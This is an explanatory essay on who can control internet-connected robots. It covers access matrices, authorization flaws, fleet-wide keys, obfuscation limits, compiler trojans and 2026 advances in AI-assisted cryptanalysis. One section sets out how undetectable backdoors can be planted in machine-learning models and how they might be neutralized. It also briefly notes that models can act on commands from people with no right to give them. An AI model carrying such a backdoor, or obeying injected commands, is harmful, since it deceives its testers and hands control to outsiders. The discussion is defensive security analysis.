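# Access control, secrecy and third-party takeover of robots and computer systems

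## Who controls a machine, and through what

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use a machine and what each user may do with it. On an office computer, it mostly protects files. On a robot vacuum, a car or a humanoid robot, it determines who can move the machine, look through its cameras or replace its software. A third party here means anyone other than the owner or an operator the owner has chosen, including the manufacturer when it acts without the owner's consent. Takeover means that a third party gains the power to command the machine, even if they never use that power.

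The basic ideas about access control come from the years when many people shared one large computer. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) gave the original aim as keeping one user's malice or error from harming the others. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) divided the harm into reading information without permission, changing it without permission, and preventing the rightful user from using the system. On a robot, that means a stranger who watches through the camera, alters what the machine does, or locks the owner out. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the same system. This is still a problem for robots on the internet, because they too are shared computers. One household paid for the robot, but the manufacturer, a cloud company, a repair shop and sometimes thousands of other customers all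 have some connection to the systems that run it.

### From the phone to the motors

Suppose an owner at work uses an app to send a robot at home to the kitchen. The app usually sends the request to a server that the manufacturer operates, often on machines rented from a cloud host, rather than directly to the robot. Software there looks up the account, finds the robot and sends the command to a message broker, a server that relays commands and status reports between machines, apps and the company. The robot keeps a connection to the broker open, so the command reaches its main computer almost at once. That computer plans a route and sends a stream of small instructions to the motor controllers, the circuit boards that set how hard each motor pushes.

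Some newer robots put a large AI model between the command and the route. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into a planner, a policy that picks the next action, and a control stage that turns the action into motor commands. It points out that a compromised cloud service can change what the robot physically does by altering the information the model receives, without anyone tampering with the robot itself.

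In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid and found the cloud route with its broker, a Bluetooth connection, and a separate data link between phone and robot. Inside were two computers and a supervising program that started the network and software-update services before the program that makes the robot walk. Finding out who can command such a machine requires checking every route, because a strong check on the app does not protect the Bluetooth link.

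In MQTT, a common broker protocol, machines publish messages through the broker on named channels called topics and subscribe to the topics they need. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary smart building. A badge reader publishes the scanned code. A cloud service that subscribes to the reader's topic checks the code and, if the badge is valid, publishes a message on the door lock's topic. The lock then opens. The lock has no contact with the badge or its holder, so any client that the broker allows to publish on the lock's topic can open the door.

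A broker makes devices easier to administer. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) notes that it puts authentication, access rules and logs in one place, so a misconfigured or compromised broker can affect many devices at once. Some home systems drop the broker and connect a household server to each device separately. This removes one intermediary, but the household server then becomes the most damaging single point of compromise.

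Different people can issue commands at different points along the path to the machine. The owner, an operator with an account, or anyone holding the unlocked phone can send them from the phone. The manufacturer's staff and software can send them from the company's servers, and the cloud host controls the computers those servers run on. A repairer may have a service account, or may open the case and plug in a cable. Manufacturer and repairer do not always want the same thing. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) describes a 2023 Polish case in which outside firms servicing Newag trains unintentionally triggered software controls that the manufacturer had built in.

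An outsider with no account on a machine and no physical connection to it may still have access to the network that carries its commands. In *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested smart plugs, lights, cameras and a home hub on a controlled household network. They recorded the proofs of identity that the official apps sent and reused them from a different computer on the same network. The devices often accepted the commands sent this way, because they checked that a proof was valid but not that it was fresh or came from the right controller.

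### Authentication and authorization

A request to a machine must pass two separate checks. Authentication checks who or what is making the request. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization checks whether that requester may perform a specific action on a specific machine, and NIST defines it as granting or denying access rights.

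Saltzer and Schroeder used an airline to illustrate the difference between verifying who someone is and deciding what they may do. A reservation agent and a boarding agent can both prove that they work there, but only the boarding agent may print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to withhold that power from the reservation agent so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

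The same gap can occur in a robot service. Ana and Ben each own a robot from the same company. Ana logs in with her own password, so the server identifies her correctly. Her app then sends a command together with a robot's serial number. If the server checks only the login, Ana can move Ben's robot by sending its serial number. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, describes this failure as very common in *Broken Object Level Authorization* (2023) and explains that servers tend to rely on the identifier in the request to select which object to act on.

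Curry reports in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that he and fellow researchers could unlock, start and locate cars from Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura over the internet with only the vehicle identification number. They could also change the registered ownership and cut off the real owner's remote control. Knowing the number is no evidence that someone owns the car, since on most cars anyone can read it through the windscreen.

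Ownership of a machine is partly an entry in somebody's database. Fang and colleagues model the user, the home device and the cloud as separate parties, where the cloud records who owns the device and certain requests can change that record. The researchers used a language model to translate the access rules of 27 devices into formal logic, then exhaustively checked the result for any sequence of events that broke a stated security goal. They found 35 flaws, 30 of them previously unknown, and built working attacks for all 30 on their own devices. The flaws are in the design of the rules, so a perfect implementation would still have them.

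Missing authorization also seems to be the more persistent of the two problems. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which combines test data from over 2.8 million applications with a survey of practitioners, ranks broken access control first and authentication failures seventh. The report suggests that standard login frameworks are reducing login failures. A company can buy a login system, but it has to write its own rules about which robot belongs to whom. The ranking covers web applications and reflects what testers can find with automated tools, so it is only indirect evidence about robots, though the servers behind robot apps are similar software.

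Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy was complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. They were skeptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because authority can change. For example, if a robot's server relies on a check made before the robot was sold, the previous owner's phone can still control it.

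### The access matrix

Lampson's access matrix is the standard way to write down who may do what. Each row is a party (he called it a domain), each column is an object that needs protection, and each cell lists the party's rights over that object. A small matrix for an imaginary home robot might look like this.

| | Movement | Camera | Firmware | The access list itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | command | view | approve updates | change |
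| Operator (say, a carer) | command | view | none | none |
| Manufacturer | none | none | install approved updates | none |
| Repairer | command, during a repair | none | reinstall | none |

An outsider has no row in the access table, and therefore no permissions. An outsider can take over a machine in two broad ways. They can obtain a credential (a password, key, token or certificate) that belongs to someone with permissions, or they can send a request by a route where nothing checks the table.

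Lampson also wrote rules for changing the table. A party with the "owner" right over an object can add rights to anyone's cell in that object's column. A right can carry a flag that lets its holder pass it on, and leaving out the flag prevents a subordinate from giving others access. He left open whether an owner should be able to remove another party's rights. He proposed that, if owners could do this, there should be a "protected" right they could not remove, mainly so that a faulty program could not shut out the debugger examining it. A manufacturer's update channel that the buyer cannot switch off works like a protected right, with the buyer in the faulty program's position.

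Reading one cell of the table at a time can be misleading. The manufacturer has no right to command movement, but it can install firmware, which includes the program that acts on movement commands. If the owner approves updates without any means of inspecting them, the right to install firmware in effect gives the manufacturer every other right in the row. Ceragioli and colleagues treat a related problem in a smart building whose doors also unlock whenever the fire alarm sounds. A device that may raise the alarm can therefore open the doors, even though it has no permission to control the locks. They search for such chains automatically. The next section discusses how far a matrix can be checked in general.

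No robot stores its access matrix in one place, either. The cloud holds the record of owners, the broker holds rules about topics, and the robot's own software may hold a third set or none. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of remotely controlled four-legged robots, Sabouri (2026) observes that authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to the next. It therefore matters how each layer handles a request that matches no rule. Amazon's device broker, which Ceragioli and colleagues analyse, refuses such requests. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this default because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets an unauthorised user in and may go unnoticed.

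### Inside the robot: ROS 2, firmware and root access

ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a widely used open-source set of software libraries through which the parts of a robot exchange messages. The camera software, route planner and wheel controller are separate programs, called nodes, which publish and subscribe to messages much as devices do through a broker. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) explains that the developers redesigned the system because the first version lacked many features that commercial products need.

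According to the official ROS documentation, the security features in ROS 2 use three files to establish a program's identity and three more to establish what it may do, but they are off by default even when all six files are in place. After a developer turns them on, a program with faulty files still starts without protection unless the developer has also chosen the strict setting. On a robot left at the defaults, a program that can join the internal network can therefore send messages to the wheels, just as the route planner can.

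Firmware is the software that the manufacturer installs on a device and replaces through updates. Root access is unrestricted control of a computer's operating system. On a robot's main computer, a party with root access can usually rewrite the software that checks access, along with any logs the computer keeps. Lampson described the same kind of privilege on the machines of his time, where only a program in "supervisor state" could operate the attached devices, change the memory protection or halt the machine.

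### Three meanings of secrecy

People who call a robot's controls "secret" may mean any of three things, and the evidence about each is different.

Secrecy of credentials is the kind that security engineering depends on. A key is short, and a company can store it in a protected place and replace it after a leak. But if a manufacturer stores the same key, known as a fleet-wide secret, in every unit of a product, a person who extracts it from one robot has the key to all of them. The comparison of home systems mentioned earlier describes the same problem in households, where reusing one key across several devices undoes much of the benefit of connecting to each separately.

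Secrecy of design means hiding how a system works, including its protocols, file formats and internal commands. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against relying on it, because a published design allows outside reviewers to look for faults and because it is "simply not realistic" to keep a widely distributed system secret. A robot on sale is widely distributed, since every buyer takes home a complete copy. Hiding the design may still slow an attacker down, but it cannot serve as a key, because the company has no way to change the design in thousands of homes once someone has worked it out.

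Concealment of control means keeping the owner from knowing that somebody else can command the machine or is doing so. It does not require a broken key or a hidden design, because a manufacturer with valid credentials can connect through the ordinary channel without the owner seeing anything unusual. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed detection as a possible substitute for prevention. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock, which a thief can break into only by leaving damage for the next user to find. They doubted that this approach would work for computers, where break-ins rarely cause physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the record of tampering. With an internet-connected robot, the most complete log may also be on the manufacturer's servers, where the owner cannot read it.

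### When the machine moves

Most of this theory was developed for stored information, but a robot can physically injure people. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second carries about 225 joules, roughly the energy of a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. A legged robot also has to balance continually, correcting itself between 100 and 1,000 times a second. According to the same survey, a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make it mistime a step on stairs and fall.

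The delay figure applies to a hard case. Elsewhere Sabouri treats 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for ordinary handheld control, and a robot that balances using its own onboard computer depends much less on the link. Only 15 of the survey's sources are peer-reviewed work with tests on four-legged robots, and most of the others concern drones, cars and other machines. But the general argument does not depend on exact numbers. Disconnecting an office computer from the network is usually a safe response to an intruder, whereas disconnecting a robot halfway up a staircase may hurt someone.

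*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. Extending a robot's arm is fine in an empty room but dangerous when a child is standing in front of the robot, even if the command comes from the owner, who is authorized to send it. An access matrix does not record where the child is. A robot therefore needs a safety gate, which blocks physically dangerous actions whoever requests them, as well as an authorization gate, which blocks actions that the operator has not approved. The safety gate alone is not enough, because it would let a stranger drive the robot slowly and carefully out of the front door.

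## What can be proved about permissions and secrets

The sixteen-cell access matrix in the previous section could mislead anyone who read it one cell at a time. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can work out, for every matrix and set of rules for changing it, whether a stranger could ever gain a right over the machine.

### Whether a right can leak

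In their model, a system has a fixed list of rights and a fixed list of commands. Each command begins with a test on the matrix, such as "if this party holds the owner right over this object". If the test passes, the command carries out one or more simple actions, each of which enters or deletes a right in a cell or creates or destroys a row or column. A home robot might have a sharing command that tests whether Ana owns the robot and then enters "view camera" in Ben's cell. A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not already hold it. A starting matrix is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands, however long, leaks that right.

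By this definition, Ana's deliberate sharing is also a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing the trusted parties from the matrix before checking for leaks, so that any leak found could happen without their help.

The proof represents a Turing machine as an access matrix. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and rewrites one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. Work going back to Alan Turing in 1936 showed that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will stop. Harrison and colleagues gave each square of the tape its own row and column. The symbol in a square becomes a right in the cell where that square's row and column meet, so the tape runs down the diagonal. The machine's current state is another right, stored in the diagonal cell for the square the head is reading. An "own"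 right beside the diagonal records which square comes next. For a tape that reads A, B, C, with the head on the middle square and the machine in state q, the matrix looks like this.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | A | own | |
| Square 2 | | B, q | own |
| Square 3 | | | C, end |

Each instruction of the machine becomes one command. For the instruction "in state q, reading B, write D, move left and switch to state p", the command tests for q and B together in one diagonal cell and for an "own" right that identifies the square to the left. It then replaces B with D, deletes q, and enters p in the left-hand square's diagonal cell. If the head runs past the last square, another command creates a new row and column. Only one command can pass its test at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for "stopped" appears in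 the matrix if and only if the machine stops. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any Turing machine stops, which no algorithm can do.

Since a single Turing machine can imitate all the others, there is even one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can tell which starting matrices are safe. Searching through longer and longer sequences of commands will eventually find a leak if one is possible, but otherwise the search may run forever without establishing that the matrix is safe.

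An algorithm can answer the question for some restricted sets of rules. Harrison and colleagues proved that one exists when every command performs only one action. Few real systems are that simple, because even "create a file and make its creator the owner" takes two. An algorithm also exists when no command can create new rows or columns, since the matrix then has only finitely many possible states. With three rights per cell, the sixteen-cell robot matrix has 48 yes-or-no entries and so about 280 trillion possible states. A checker needs to visit only the states that the rules can reach, perhaps a few hundred for a household robot.

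Other researchers looked for useful systems that an algorithm can check quickly. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes the "take-grant" model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, 1976. In this model, a party can take rights from another party, or grant rights to it, only along links that already exist, and the time for the check grows only in proportion to the size of the system. The chapter also covers later work by Minsky and Sandhu on the boundary between decidable and undecidable systems.

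For robots, I would not read the theorem as much of an obstacle.

The parties and objects around one household machine hardly change, so its rules fall in the finite case. A manufacturer's cloud service is harder because it creates accounts and registers devices every day, but its designers can choose rules that a checker can handle. The theorem also allows a checker to return "don't know" and leave the hard cases to a person. The known failures had little to do with undecidability. For example, if a server doesn't check who owns a serial number, any tester with two accounts can find the fault.

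### The confused deputy

A correct matrix can still fail when one program acts for several people. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

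Every check worked. The user had no right to access the billing file, and the operating system would have refused a direct request. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of teaching slides, traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, one from the user and one from the system. The compiler ran as a single program with both, so the operating system could not determine which one a request was supposed to use.

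Adding a special rule about the billing file would have protected only that file. Hardy's answer was the capability, a token that both names an object and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described a drawback of capabilities, which is that once they have spread, it is hard to find out who holds them and to take them back.

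The mix-up between Ana's and Ben's robots in the previous section has the same structure. The company's server has the right to command every robot because it relays everyone's commands. If it accepts Ana's login and then uses its own right to command Ben's robot, it is a confused deputy. The broker passes the command on because it comes from a legitimate server. A safer server would attach Ana's authority to the command, so that the broker or the robot could refuse it. Robots that take orders through a language model have the same problem, because the model may act on text from someone who has no right to give orders.

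### Kerckhoffs's principle and the value of a hidden design

Access rules depend on credentials staying secret, and the advice to hide the key rather than the design is much older than computers. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system must not depend on its own secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Another is that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like. A robot with a permanent key in its firmware fails this requirement even if its cipher is excellent.

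Kerckhoffs's principle allows a designer to keep a design secret. The best argument for doing so is that it slows attackers down, and a defender may need only a little time. Swire, in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), argued that hiding works best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and cannot easily share what they learn. These conditions hold for a hidden trap at a military base but not for a robot on general sale, whose buyers can experiment for months and post the results.

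The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the Skipjack cipher and kept it classified until 1998. Soon after its release, outside cryptographers found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but it did not break the full cipher. Secrecy was an extra layer of protection for a design that did not need it. The maker of the MIFARE Classic smart card also kept the card's cipher secret. The cards were already used in many transit systems and buildings around the world when researchers reconstructed the cipher in 2007 and 2008, partly by photographing the chip under a microscope, and found it weak.

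The case for hiding a design has always rested on analysis being slow and expensive, and the delay that hiding provides is probably getting shorter. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. That claim is about software in general, and the researchers did not measure how long a robot's undocumented protocol would resist analysis.

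### One key in 7,000 robots

The danger of a fleet-wide secret is easy to underestimate, because the chance that somebody extracts the key from any particular robot may be tiny. Take a fleet of 7,000 robots and suppose, purely for illustration, that each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of having its key extracted. Call that chance *p* and the number of robots *n*. A given robot gets through the year with probability 1 − *p*, or 0.9999. If the robots are independent, all 7,000 get through with probability 0.9999^7000, which is about 0.497. The chance that at least one key gets out is therefore

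1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.9999^7000 ≈ 0.503.

If every robot has its own key, one extraction exposes one robot, and the expected number exposed in a year is 7,000 × 0.0001, or 0.7. If they all share a key, one extraction exposes all 7,000, and the expected number is 0.503 × 7,000, or about 3,500. These numbers rise over a product's life if the company never changes the key.

| Years on sale | Chance that a shared key is out | Expected robots exposed, shared key | Expected robots exposed, separate keys |
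|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3,520 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 75% | 5,270 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 97% | 6,790 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 6,990 | 7 |

To keep the yearly risk to a shared key below 1%, the company would need to reduce *p* to about 1 in 700,000. If it sold more robots, *p* would have to be even lower.

The assumption of independence is wrong in practice, and it could make the estimated risk too high or too low. Most owners will never open the case, so the real risk depends on whether a few skilled people take an interest. But a key that opens 7,000 robots attracts more of those people than a key that opens one. Separate keys help most when an attacker must spend hours taking each robot apart, and less when extraction works over the internet and can easily be repeated on each robot. The calculation applies to real products. Unitree put shared keys in several of its robots, as the next section describes.

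### Hiding a key inside software

A company that wants to keep a shared key secret might obfuscate the program that contains it, scrambling the code so that nobody can read the key out. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2001) proves that no method can turn every program into a "virtual black box", meaning that a person who holds the scrambled program learns nothing beyond what they could learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs.

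The core of the proof uses two small programs. Program C contains two long random strings, α and β, and outputs β when its input is α and zero otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only send inputs has almost no chance of guessing α, and therefore of telling C from a dummy program that always outputs zero. Someone who holds C's code, however badly scrambled, can run D on it. The scrambled code still behaves like C, so D outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 for the dummy. The code therefore reveals something that using the program does not. Barak and colleagues then merged C and D into one program. They also showed that, if secure encryption and signature schemes exist, some of them reveal their keys to anyone who holds working code, however scrambled.

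These programs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding particular things. For example, a robot can check a password without storing it by storing the output of a one-way function applied to the password, then comparing that with the output for whatever is entered. Under suitable assumptions, an attacker who reads the stored value can only try guesses.

Later research concentrated on indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker goal that Barak and colleagues had also defined. If two programs have the same size and always produce the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody should be able to tell which one has been scrambled. This definition does not refer to secrets, but Sahai and Waters (2014) showed how to use it to hide a key inside an encryption program. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) built such a scheme from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded, though one of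 them would fail against a large quantum computer. Their construction is a proof of feasibility and is far too slow for a commercial device.

Companies that need something practical use "white-box" cryptography, which blends a key into large lookup tables, but its record is poor. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2004) recovered the key from the first published white-box version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, in about a billion steps of computation.

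Even if a robot maker could hide a program's contents perfectly, an attacker could still use the program. If every robot contains an unreadable program that signs messages in the fleet's name, an attacker can copy it to a laptop and use it to sign any message.

### What secure hardware adds

Secure hardware is meant to stop attackers from copying keys. A secure element is a small separate chip that generates or stores a key and uses it on request, but has no command for releasing it. An attacker with root access to the robot's main computer can still ask the chip to sign things, but cannot copy the key, so they lose the ability to sign when the owner removes their access or unplugs the machine. The chip adds to the cost of each unit and does not help if a server never checks the key.

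Chips can also leak their secret keys. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab described EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon security chips, including the ones in some YubiKey login tokens. He measured a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it computed a signature, and recovered the private key from small differences in timing. The flaw had gone undetected for about 14 years, through some 80 formal security evaluations. The attack required specialist equipment and physical possession of the token, which would be a serious hurdle for a thief who wanted one robot but a small one for a thief who wanted a key that opened thousands.

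Some attacks on a chip that holds a secret key need only the chip's replies. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports on work by researchers in San Diego and Nancy on RSA, a widely used system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The researchers attacked RSA without padding, the extra data normally added to a message before the key operation, and tested their method on commercial security modules that keep their keys inside. The attacker sends the module billions of chosen values or more and uses the replies to reduce the computation needed. For a 1024-bit key, the work falls from about 2^80 operations to 2^65, which a wealthy state might manage. For the 2048-bit keys in common use, it falls from 2^112 to 2^90, which remains out of reach. Most ordinary uses of RSA include padding. A server that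 noticed billions of strange requests could also cut the attacker off, but nobody is watching a chip inside a robot that the attacker owns.

### Control that inspection cannot find

An owner who reads a robot's source code may still miss concealed control. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined altering a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. Anyone who read the altered compiler's source code would notice, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a compiler. He could then delete them from the source code and translate the clean source with the altered compiler, which would produce another altered compiler. After that, none of the source code would show the alterations, but every newly compiled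 copy of the login program would still accept his password.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) offers a partial answer, which is to translate the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to translate the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with and the process is repeatable, the final file should match the original compiler bit for bit. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained the same one.

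The test needs the source code, the build instructions and another compiler that can compile the code. A robot's buyer usually has none of these. Even if the manufacturer published its source code, the buyer would have to trust that the robot was running it.

The problem is harder for robots that use trained AI models, because a model has no source code in the usual sense to read. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest company hired to train a model can deliver one that works normally but changes its answer whenever the company slightly alters the input in a secret way.

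Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The trainer adds a part to the model that checks fine details of the input for a valid signature and, if it finds one, makes the model give the trainer's chosen answer. Even billions of ordinary test inputs will practically never contain a valid signature by accident, so the model passes testing. Someone who has seen a triggering input still cannot make new ones. But an examiner who inspects the model's internals may notice the signature check.

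They also proved a stronger result for one training method, random Fourier features, which begins by drawing many random numbers. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Without the secret, no efficient test can tell these numbers from honest ones, even if the examiner has the entire model and all the training data. The proof assumes that a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve. It does not cover the training of large modern models in general, and nobody has established whether a backdoor can be hidden this well in them.

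The 2022 paper includes a way to make such a backdoor persist through further training, so it can survive some attempts to remove it. However, removing a backdoor may not require finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and colleagues, gives methods that work when the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. For example, if the true relationship between input and answer is linear, the user can get the answer for an input *x* by picking a random *r*, running the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracting the second answer from the first. The model never receives *x* itself, so a trigger inside *x* does not reach it. Repeating this with different random values filters out occasional wrong answers.

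Whether this helps a robot depends on the task. A model that predicts a motor's temperature from its current might follow a simple pattern, but recognizing a child in a kitchen doesn't follow one, and adding random numbers to a camera image would make it unreadable. The removal proofs therefore offer little for vision and planning models at present.

A buyer who cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit its effects. A safety gate that caps a robot arm's speed works whether a bad command comes from a fault, an intruder or a backdoor introduced in training, provided whoever planted the backdoor did not also write the gate.

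### The cryptography underneath in December 2026

All of this assumes that the ciphers and signatures work. Robots use them to encrypt the link to the cloud, to prove identity and to check updates. The manufacturer signs new firmware with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a public key, often one that the factory wrote permanently into a chip. Every robot can contain the same public key because it is not a secret, but anyone who could work out the private key from it could sign firmware for the entire fleet.

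AI systems made significant progress against cryptography in 2026. The clearest case is HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers by a team that included researchers at Leiden University. No product used HAWK, but it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic reported on 28 July that Claude Mythos Preview, guided by one researcher, had found a previously unused symmetry in the lattice behind HAWK. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key dropped from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the attack and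 withdrew the scheme the next day.

The same model made the best attack on a shortened form of AES, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, and it does not work on full AES. The model's attack on LEA, a cipher for small low-power devices, is more practical and recovers the key of a 13-round version in under an hour on a desktop computer. Full LEA has 24 rounds, so devices that use it properly are unaffected.

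RSA's security depends heavily on key size. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, on 3 September. He used a known algorithm and sped up the software with help from AI coding agents. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. Later that month, PostQuantum.com reported that someone working with Claude had factored the 896-bit RSA-896.

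These numbers are much shorter than the 2048-bit numbers that current products use. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts an 862-bit key at the strength of a 74-bit symmetric key, which both sides share. The usual figure for RSA-2048 is 112 bits, so breaking it by the same method would take about 2^38 (275 billion) times as much work. At Lu's prices, that would cost roughly $100 quadrillion, or about a thousand years of the world's economic output.

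For 1024-bit keys, which have about 80 bits of security, the same rough calculation gives 64 times Lu's cost, or $26 million, which a government could pay. The calculation leaves out some steps that scale badly and would raise the cost, but newer methods lower it. A Russian report, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) ("Outdated encryption cracked in seconds"), says that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with academic researchers, found a way to share the work of factoring across many 1024-bit keys, so that each additional key takes about a thirtieth of the computation it did before. Giving each robot its own 1024-bit key would therefore protect a fleet less well than it once did. US standards stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit RSA after 2013, but a machine with such a key fixed in its chip still has it.

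Quantum computers threaten RSA at any practical key size, as well as the shorter elliptic-curve keys that have replaced it in many devices. Estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA have fallen quickly. Gidney and Ekerå calculated in 2019 that factoring a 2048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million in 2025, and Webster, Berent and colleagues reduced it to under 100,000 in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026). These are theoretical designs, and each depends on assumptions about how reliable the hardware will be.

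The replacement schemes came under attack as well. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, the standard for signatures. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found it far short of breaking either one. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest standard versions. The algorithm gains its advantage as a certain building block of the lattice grows, but both standards keep that block at a fixed size and add more blocks instead. The panel expects refinements soon and still recommends moving to the new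 standards, since a much smaller quantum computer would break existing systems.

Two days later the NSA urged the operators and vendors of US national security systems to speed up that move immediately. According to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. A US official told the Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published. Nobody has said publicly what that discovery is or how serious it is. On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems.

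Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces the rumour that a laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA to a blog comment, which its author later struck through, and a social media post that Elon Musk amplified. As of 5 December 2026, nobody has shown a practical attack on RSA-2048, 256-bit elliptic curves or full AES. The undisclosed finding is a reason to be less confident of that than a year ago.

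### Keys that have to last ten years

A robot sold this month with a ten-year life will still be working in December 2036, after the last dates in the US and British schedules for moving to post-quantum cryptography. According to MeriTalk, the US government's most important systems must use post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and the rest must follow by 2035. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* reports similar British target dates of 2031 and 2035. Neither schedule is written for household robots, but they show how long two governments expect to rely on today's keys.

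An eavesdropper can record a robot's encrypted video today and decrypt it years later if a suitable quantum computer arrives, so changing the keys in 2032 would not protect footage from 2027. A firmware signature is in danger only once somebody can forge it. The manufacturer can therefore wait longer to replace it, but acting too late is worse, because a forged update would then look exactly like a genuine one. The company could not safely send out a repair, since the robots would accept an attacker's fake repair just as readily.

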